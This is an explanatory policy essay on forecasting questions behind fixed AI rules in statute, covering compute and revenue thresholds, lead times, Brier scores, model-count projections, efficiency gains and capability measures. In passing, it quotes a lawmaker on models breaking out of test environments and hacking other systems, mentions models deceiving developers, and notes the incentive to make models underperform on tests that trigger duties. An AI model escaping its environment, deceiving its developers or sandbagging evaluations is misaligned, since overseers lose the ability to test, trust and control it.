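# Forecasting Questions for Lawmakers to Answer Before Fixing AI Rules in Statute

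## Why a fixed AI rule depends on a forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) keeps changing after a law regulating it is final. To set out who must comply and from when, a legislature usually writes fixed terms into the law, such as an amount of computing power, a sum of money, a list of uses, a date or a definition. Lawmakers choose these with current AI systems in mind. Whether those terms still suit the systems of three or five years later depends on how fast developers scale up their models, how cheap the models become and who runs them. A legislature that fixes a number is therefore making a forecast, even if no lawmaker thinks of it as one.

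### What AI statutes fix

Compute thresholds get the most attention. Training a large model means adjusting billions of parameters through an enormous number of arithmetic steps, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act uses this count to sort general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. A model with "high-impact capabilities" falls into a stricter class, and the article presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced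 models, so the standard rises as those models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, defines a "frontier model" by a fixed compute threshold, with no rebuttable presumption. In the wording that the California Department of Technology reproduces, a frontier model is a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

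SB 53 also has a revenue threshold. It defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only these companies must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must produce a shorter transparency report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill from days before it passed, lists the $500 million figure among changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The earlier figure was $100 million, so the threshold was negotiated.

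The AI Act is again the main example of a law that lists uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and a longer set of "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. The duties for that kind of high-risk use start on 2 December 2027. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

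Some people in the field want legislatures to fix less in statute. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He was supporting a bill that would license such verifiers, so the remark is partly advocacy. Fixed numbers do have advantages. Under SB 53's criteria for future revisions, a developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result. A threshold of "more than 10^26 operations" meets those criteria fairly well, while a term like "dangerous" meets them poorly.

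### How a rule comes to misfit

A fixed rule can end up covering too many companies. As computing gets cheaper, dozens of companies can afford a training run that only a handful could afford when the rule was drafted, and an absolute compute threshold starts to cover models well behind the frontier. The regulator's staff then spend their time on paperwork from companies that lawmakers never had in mind.

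The same compute threshold can also catch too few models, even while it catches too many. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from a given amount of compute. If one of them matches today's best model with a tenth of the operations, the new model may fall below the threshold despite having all the capabilities that worried the legislature. Revenue thresholds can miss a laboratory that has $3 billion from investors but no product to sell, because it has almost no revenue. A federal bill of July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), went part of the way towards closing this gap. Its definition of a "large frontier developer" required both at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months and more than $50 million in revenue, so the laboratory with no product would still have escaped the duties on large developers.

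Lists and definitions miss things too. The AI Act became law with eight banned practices, and a 2026 amendment added a ninth, on apps that generate non-consensual sexual images. SB 53 treats loss of control over a model as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A different kind of event alarmed Congress in 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes her on models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Such an intrusion would not meet SB 53's loss-of-control test if nobody was hurt, though it might qualify under a separate provision on models that deceive their developers. The July FRONTIER text dropped the injury condition.

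A duty can have the right scope and still start at the wrong time. It starts too early if nobody can yet say what compliance requires. The AI Act's high-risk rules were on course to start too early because the technical standards that companies would follow did not exist, and the EU postponed the rules in 2026. A duty starts too late if the harm happens first, or if other models have already replaced the ones it addresses.

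A rule can also bind someone who no longer controls the risk. Most duties in these laws fall on the developer, which makes sense while the developer runs the model on its own servers and can monitor, restrict or withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and no order to the developer can recall the copies. The July FRONTIER text listed the release of model weights among the changes that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, which places the check at the last point where it could help. How much this loss of control matters depends on how soon freely downloadable models reach the capabilities in question.

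### Legislative lead time

These misfits all grow with legislative lead time, the time from drafting a rule to the day it binds anyone. The AI Act is the best-documented case. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission publishes its proposal | 21 April 2021 | – |
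| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| First eight bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| General date of application; fines for providers of general-purpose models become possible | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring apply | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
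| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added one during negotiations, which were still running when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they settled on a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. The first possible fine came 32 months after that choice. The negotiators therefore needed to forecast training compute at least 32 months ahead, plus however many years they expected the threshold to keep working. The forecast behind any fixed rule has to cover the rule's lead time plus its intended life.

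California moved faster. The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. But the 10^26 figure dates from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, so it was already more than two years old when the law took effect.

Congress has been quick to draft AI rules but has not enacted them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, and the draft's sponsors introduced the core of it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post from that week, called seven weeks fast for Congress on any subject. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. In November, four months after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Rep. Lori Trahan released a revised version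 that expanded the July definition of catastrophic risk to include a new category, risk from AI systems that train their own more powerful successors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

As of 4 December 2026, none of the three serious federal AI bills had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

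- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, which Sen. Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost at once, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim called that delay the bill's biggest problem.

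The eighteen months are also only the last part of the delay. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. If the next Congress enacted the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, which would be quick, most of its measures would take effect in January 2029, some 25 months after the draft appeared. Even then, the law might not be fully effective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that one proposed federal check on new models would bind only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. If CAISI lacked the staff and tools to keep up with every release, the requirement would have little force whatever its start date.

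### Collingridge's dilemma

If lawmakers wait until they know more, the technology may become harder to control, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, so much else has grown up around the technology that control is costly and slow. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

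Collingridge thought the effects of a young technology were too uncertain for better forecasting to be the answer, so his book recommends decisions that people can recognise as mistakes and reverse easily. This is a serious objection to relying on forecasts, but it applies most strongly to predictions of broad social consequences. AI statutes mostly depend on narrower quantities, such as the size of the largest training run in 2028 or the price of a given task, and several of these have years of data behind them. A legislature that makes its rules reversible must also still make predictions. If it orders a review every two years, it has assumed that a rule will not go badly wrong in less time.

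The dilemma applies to rules as well as machines. The 10^26 figure passed from the 2023 executive order into SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then into SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text. SB 53 also directs state officials to align their recommendations with a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes. Each copy gives companies and regulators another reason to keep the number, whether or not it still identifies the right models.

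### What makes a question forecastable

A legislator probably most wants to know whether AI will be dangerous by the time the law takes effect, but a forecaster can do very little with that question because two people could watch the same events and disagree about the answer. A usable question has a closing date, a named source of data, and resolution criteria, meaning a written test that decides how the question came out. An example is "On 31 December 2028, will the public database of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, show at least ten developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP?" A careful version would also include rules for what happens if Epoch AI stops publishing or a developer keeps its figures secret.

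Even units that look exact need this treatment. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, points out that "FLOP" leaves open the numerical precision and whether a combined multiply-and-add counts as one operation or two. For a model near a legal threshold, that factor of two can decide whether the law applies. "Leading lab" is even less precise. Sempere's forecasting group defined it as a lab that had, within the past two years, done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. That definition works only as long as somebody keeps good records of the largest run.

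A useful question must be precise and also help lawmakers decide something. Sempere complains that AI forecasting has rarely informed a particular decision, and cites a tournament on the website Metaculus that asked how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030. That question will have a clear answer, but it is hard to name a bill the answer would change. A question about how many developers will exceed 10^26 FLOP bears directly on whether to write that threshold into law.

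Forecasters answer such questions with probabilities, and the most common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The forecast is a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for one question is (*p* − *o*)², and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

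In a hypothetical example, Ann, Ben and Cara forecast the same ten questions, five of which turn out "yes". Ann gives every question a 50% chance. Ben gives five questions an 80% chance and the other five a 20% chance. Four of the events he put at 80% happen, as does one he put at 20%. Cara says 100% where Ben says 80%, and 0% where he says 20%.

| Forecaster | Working | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
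| Ann | 10 × 0.5² ÷ 10 | 0.25 |
| Ben | (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 | 0.16 |
| Cara | (8 × 0² + 2 × 1²) ÷ 10 | 0.20 |

Ann and Ben are both well calibrated, which means that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Half of the events Ann gave a 50% chance occurred, as did four in five of the events Ben gave an 80% chance. Ann's forecasts are useless for making decisions because they never distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Cara's forecasts do, but they are less accurate than Ben's because Cara is overconfident. Events that Cara called certain happened only 80% of the time.

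Brier scores mean little without the questions behind them. Sempere cites a study in which experts scored 0.07 on forecasts 25 years ahead, much better than Ann's 0.25. But the study concerned "slow-motion variables" in world politics, and a forecaster can do well on such questions by predicting no change. Scores may also use different scales. Brier's original formula adds the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so Ann would get 0.5.

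The Brier score works worst for rare disasters, which are the subject of much AI legislation. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, where forecasters who say 0% look better than those who say 2% until the catastrophe comes. Even afterwards, the 2% forecasters' Brier scores are only slightly better. Over fifty years with one catastrophe, a forecaster who said 2% every year averages 0.0196, and one who said 0% averages 0.0200. A committee comparing those records would see almost no difference, although only the 2% forecast gave it a reason to legislate.

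## Training compute and how many models a threshold catches

A legislature that writes a compute threshold into law needs to know when the first model will cross it and how many models will be above it a few years later. The number of models is much harder to forecast than the date, because it depends on every developer's training runs rather than mostly on the largest one.

### When the first model crosses

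Suppose the largest training run so far used C operations, and the record grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the record will be C × g^t. Setting that equal to a threshold T and taking logarithms gives the crossing time in years:

t = ln(T/C) / ln(g)

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a growth factor of 4.6 a year. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 4.76 times GPT-4's compute, so reaching it at that rate would take ln(4.76) ÷ ln(4.6) years, which is 1.56 ÷ 1.53, or just over a year. The first model above the threshold would then have appeared in spring 2024. The first that Epoch AI estimates to be above it is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, almost a year later than projected.

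Yet the trend had not slowed. Growth of 4.6 times a year for 23 months after GPT-4 would give 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10^26. The record rose in one large step because developers build a bigger cluster of chips, train a model on it, and may then set no new record until the next cluster is ready. The formula assumes smooth growth, so it can be right about the trend and still be a year off about when a model will cross a threshold.

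Errors in g have a fairly small effect on the crossing date. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. From a record of 5 × 10^26, a threshold of 10^28 is 2.2 years away at the low rate and 1.7 years away at the high one. An error in C can shift the date more. If some company has secretly trained a model with ten times the compute of the known record, the crossing comes ln(10)/ln(5) = 1.4 years sooner. By the same calculation, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the leader's, and grows at the same rate, crosses the threshold 1.4 years after the leader.

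The largest publicly known training run has hardly grown since Grok-3. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 5 times a year from Grok-3 would have produced a run of nearly 6 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Secrecy probably explains part of the gap. One guess, in the LessWrong forum post *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, is that a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is still well short of the trend.

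The big companies also used a lot of their compute for experiments to find better training methods, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A company that can match the record-holder with a smaller run has little reason to set a record. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives growth of 5 times a year, but that figure is an average over the whole period since 2020, so a recent pause would barely change it.

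Growth in training compute could also slow because training runs may stop getting longer. Epoch AI found that frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Without other increases to compensate, compute growth would then fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 17. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, although the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023.

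### Forecasts of the number of models

In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, one of the first detailed forecasts of model counts. They first project the total compute developers will use each year, assuming it grows about 4.1 times a year. They then divide the compute for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern of past years. They also assume what share of the total goes to the largest model, which sets the top of the size range. From these inputs, they simulate each year's models many times and count how many exceed each threshold.

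In a hypothetical year, developers use 10^27 FLOP on training. The largest model takes 20% of it, or 2 × 10^26, and another 30% goes to ten models that average 3 × 10^25 each. If the total quadruples and the split stays the same, the largest model grows to 8 × 10^26 and the next ten average 1.2 × 10^26. Most of those ten have then probably crossed 10^26, and many smaller models have passed 10^25, but the number of models close to the largest in training compute has not changed.

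Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306), and 81 with more than 10^26 (45 to 148). They forecast that more new models will cross each threshold every year than the year before. If the threshold instead moves with the largest training run and covers every model within a factor of ten of it, the median is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. These counts exclude versions that other companies adapt from an existing model, so a law that included those versions would cover more models.

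Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with the models that appeared. This is a reasonable check on the general shape of their forecast, but it is weak evidence about the thresholds that legislatures use, because only a handful of models had passed 10^25 by the end of 2023 and no known model had passed 10^26. Their assumed growth of 4.1 times a year also looks high. The total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Over four years, the higher rate multiplies compute by 283 and the lower rate by 119. Unless developers devote a rising share of their chips to training, the lower rate suggests fewer models than Kumar and Manning's median.

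In its May 2025 projections, Epoch AI first estimates the size of each year's largest training run by multiplying the money spent on chips, the computing power each dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then places the year's other models below that run, using the distribution of model sizes since 2010. It counts only "notable" models, such as those that set a record, attract many citations or have many users. Three scenarios vary the investment, the total number of models and the number close in size to the largest.

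| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Models above 10^26 by start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI's median scenario has 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's median reaches 81. The two forecasts are further apart than these figures suggest, because Epoch AI counts only notable models, and by 2028 many models above 10^26 FLOP may not qualify as notable.

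The two medians could still both be too high. Epoch AI cut the largest cluster in its median scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion after finding that the first version needed an implausible amount of electricity. It also tested a simplified version of its model on past data. Using data up to 2022, the simplified model's forecast of the number of new models in 2024 was off by an average of 5 across four high thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. An error of that size would be small beside a forecast of 235, but the test covered years with far fewer large models, so the errors for 2030 will probably be larger.

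This work may be most useful to a committee for showing which inputs matter when. In the early years, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on how many developers stay close to the leader. By 2030 that hardly matters compared with the total number of models, because the frontier will have moved far past 10^26 in every scenario. A committee therefore needs a forecast about a few leading companies if the threshold is meant to last two years, and about the whole industry if it is meant to last five.

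### How the forecasts are doing

The best public count for scoring these forecasts is Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The list had 33 entries in November 2026, but none dates from after mid-2025, so 33 is a count for mid-2025.

Even an out-of-date count allows a rough check of the forecast. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the 33 models took about 27 months to accumulate, a rate of about 15 a year. To reach Kumar and Manning's median of 165 by the end of 2028, developers would have to add about 38 a year from mid-2025, roughly two and a half times the earlier rate. Reaching 103, the bottom of their range, would take 20 a year, a modest increase. Enough chips exist for the faster rate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and one million would be enough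 for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4. But OpenAI needs many of those chips to serve its users, and a company that could train dozens of such models may want to release only a few.

Epoch AI's projection for the higher threshold is harder to check. Its median projection was 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, which is only weeks away. The list stops in mid-2025, so it can't show whether the projection was right. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 on the list, and Epoch AI labels the Opus 4 figure of 1.5 × 10^26 speculative. Including Grok 4 brings the total to three.

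Secondhand counts add to the confusion. Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site, reported 12 models above 10^25 in April 2026, citing Epoch AI. In May it reported more than 30, again citing Epoch AI, and suggested that new releases and changes in counting might explain the jump. Neither figure fits as an update to a series that had already reached 33 in mid-2025. Anyone who presents such a count to a committee should give the date of the data and the rule for what counts as a model.

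The rule for counting modified models can change the total, so a forecast based on one rule doesn't reliably predict the workload under another. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Guidelines for the EU's AI Act treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

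### Why nobody knows the exact count

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. If they know the hardware, they can multiply the number of chips, the length of the run, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. In its work on training costs, Epoch AI assumes that this fraction is between 15% and 35% for the main phase of training. A hypothetical 100-day run on 5,000 Nvidia H800 chips, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, would use 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 15% and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 35%. The EU threshold lies between these totals, so even someone who knew the chips and the dates could not tell whether the model exceeded it.

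When a developer doesn't disclose hardware details, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known, and finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. When the researchers tested this method on models with known compute, holding each out in turn, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

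An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of the EU line. Epoch AI reports seven of these comparisons, and in two of them a model below 10^25 FLOP received an estimate above it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. No model above the line received an estimate below it. There is also reason to expect overestimates for newer models, because as training methods improve, a model can reach a high score with less compute than the curve implies.

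The published count of 33 models is uncertain. Eight of them have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI included these because of their performance and their developers' resources. Inflection-2.5 is also on the list, although its developer's description implies 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI assumed that it used at least as much compute as its predecessor, which used 10^25. Epoch AI left another 22 models off the list because it thinks they are probably below the threshold, though it cannot rule them out. Across its wider database, Epoch AI grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. If compute grows 5 times a year, a factor of 30 equals just over two years of growth.

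A regulator can estimate more accurately how many models a threshold catches if the law requires developers to report their training compute, as the AI Act does for models above its threshold. But the legislature has to choose the threshold before those reports exist.

### The arithmetic of a relative threshold

A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run grows as fast as the largest run does. If the record is 5 × 10^26, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and after a year of fivefold growth it is 2.5 × 10^26. That is why Kumar and Manning's count stays flat, and it makes this kind of threshold attractive to anyone drafting a law to keep up with events. But their count of 14 to 16 covers only each year's new models. If models stay covered once they qualify, the total after four years is about 60.

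The stability also depends on an assumption about competition. A relative threshold of this kind would catch the models trained with over a tenth of the largest run's compute, and Epoch AI's scenarios have 3, 11 or 56 such models in 2030. So a relative threshold removes most of the uncertainty that comes from how fast compute grows, but not the uncertainty about how many companies keep up.

Setting the threshold at one-tenth of the largest training run also makes every developer's legal position depend on one company's run. Before Grok-3, the largest runs with a figure on Epoch AI's list were at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 3.8 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 in a day. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best-known models, would have dropped below it, although neither had become less capable. If the largest run is secret, nobody outside the company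 knows where the threshold is. Five of the listed models with a compute figure are above it if Grok-3 is the largest run, but only two are if there is a hidden run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

### Capable models below the line

As training compute grows, more models cross a fixed threshold, but rising algorithmic efficiency (the capability developers get from a given amount of compute) lets capable models stay below it. DeepSeek-V3 is the standard example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with much lower compute limits, describes it as near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold and about a seventh of GPT-4's compute.

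Researchers disagree about the speed of this drift. One estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). A comparable estimate for image recognition is a halving every 9 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the reduction at 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for models that matched an earlier one with less compute, and found reductions of between 2 and 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. It describes that method as "quite unreliable".

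The crossing-time formula works here too, with the efficiency factor in place of g. GPT-4's training compute was 2.1 times the EU threshold. If efficiency improves 2.7 times a year, a developer could match GPT-4 with compute below the threshold after ln(2.1)/ln(2.7) = 0.75 years, or nine months. Epoch AI's range for efficiency gains, 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, gives 5 to 15 months. On any of these estimates, a developer could have matched GPT-4 from below the threshold before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

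A yearly average may be a poor guide to efficiency gains, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the move from an older neural network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. If future gains also arrive in a few big jumps, a threshold could work well for years and then fail within months. The paper also reports much smaller efficiency gains for small models. At the performance of a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations tested gave a combined gain of about 8-fold, compared with a widely used estimate of 22,000-fold over a decade. So the average rate probably overstates how quickly someone with very little compute can catch up. This is less true of a company like DeepSeek, which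 trains at a scale where the large gains apply.

No single threshold can correct for both growing compute and improving efficiency. A legislature that starts with a threshold of 10^26 and wants to keep covering only the models nearest the frontier must raise it to about 1.3 × 10^28 after three years if compute grows 5 times a year. If it instead wants to keep covering every model as capable as those that 10^26 first caught, and efficiency improves by 2.7 times a year, it must lower the threshold to about 5 × 10^24 over the same period. The two figures differ by a factor of about 2,500. The European Commission has the power to change its 10^25 threshold, but that power does not determine which aim it should pursue. A rule about the companies with the most resources should use the rising threshold. A rule about a particular danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, should use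 the falling one for as long as compute remains a usable sign of that danger.

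## When a given capability will arrive

Compute is only a proxy for the capabilities that worry legislators. A bill on biological weapons or automated hacking could instead impose a duty once a model has the dangerous capability itself. Its sponsors would then have to specify how to test for that capability, and they would want a rough idea of when models will have it. The date can depend heavily on the test, because a model may pass an exam in a skill well before the skill matters in practice.

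### Three meanings of arrival

The simplest test is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators compare models. A bill could apply, for example, to any model that solves 80% of the problems in Cybench, which come from professional hacking competitions. Such a rule is inexpensive to apply and easy to check, but it soon becomes outdated. The best Cybench score rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, according to Epoch AI, so if a committee had chosen 80% at the start of that year because it looked remote, a model would have passed it by the end. The rule would also give developers a reason to make their models do badly on the test that brings new duties, even though they train models to do well on tests they want to advertise.

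A time horizon puts ability into units that a layperson can picture: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR hires professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the average time of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In one way of writing that curve, a model with a horizon of h hours has a chance p of completing a task that takes a person t hours, where

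ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log2(h / t)

and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. To find the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, set p to 0.8, which makes the left-hand side 1.39. If h is 12 hours and b is 0.6, the answer is 12 ÷ 2^(1.39/0.6), or about 2.4 hours.

A bill that covers models able to "do a day's work" therefore has to state how reliably they must do it. In this example, the 50% and 80% horizons are 2.3 doublings apart. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical rate at about one doubling every 210 days. At that rate, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would delay the date when the bill first covers a model by 16 months.

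The hours are also easy to misread. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could finish in two hours, and its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a professional's full day of work. The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is also an average across tasks, and the model can do much better or worse on any one of them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A model below a legal threshold may therefore already be reliable at some of the tasks that the threshold was meant to keep out of reach.

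The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because horizons double every few months, an error that size hardly matters to a forecaster, but it could determine whether a model with a measured horizon of 10 hours should fall under a law that starts at 16 hours.

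The same proportional gain in time horizon can also be harder at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports re-estimated horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and finds that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

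Legislatures usually care about effects, such as more successful break-ins or more people able to make a pathogen. The cleanest way to measure an effect is a randomized experiment. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot tested a single task and compared two models rather than AI with no AI.

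Good test scores do not guarantee such effects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. A rule tied to a measured effect would fit its purpose best but take effect last, because somebody has to recruit people, run the experiment and publish the result after the model exists.

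### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts about AI benchmarks offer the best record to examine because they can be checked soonest. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and experts in fields such as AI and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first. Four of those 38 concerned AI's performance on tests and in competition, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

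| Outcome reached | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no event, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82 (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Four related questions are a small sample, and one burst of progress could make all four forecasts wrong. But the participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the price of renewable hydrogen by 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual price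 was $7.50.

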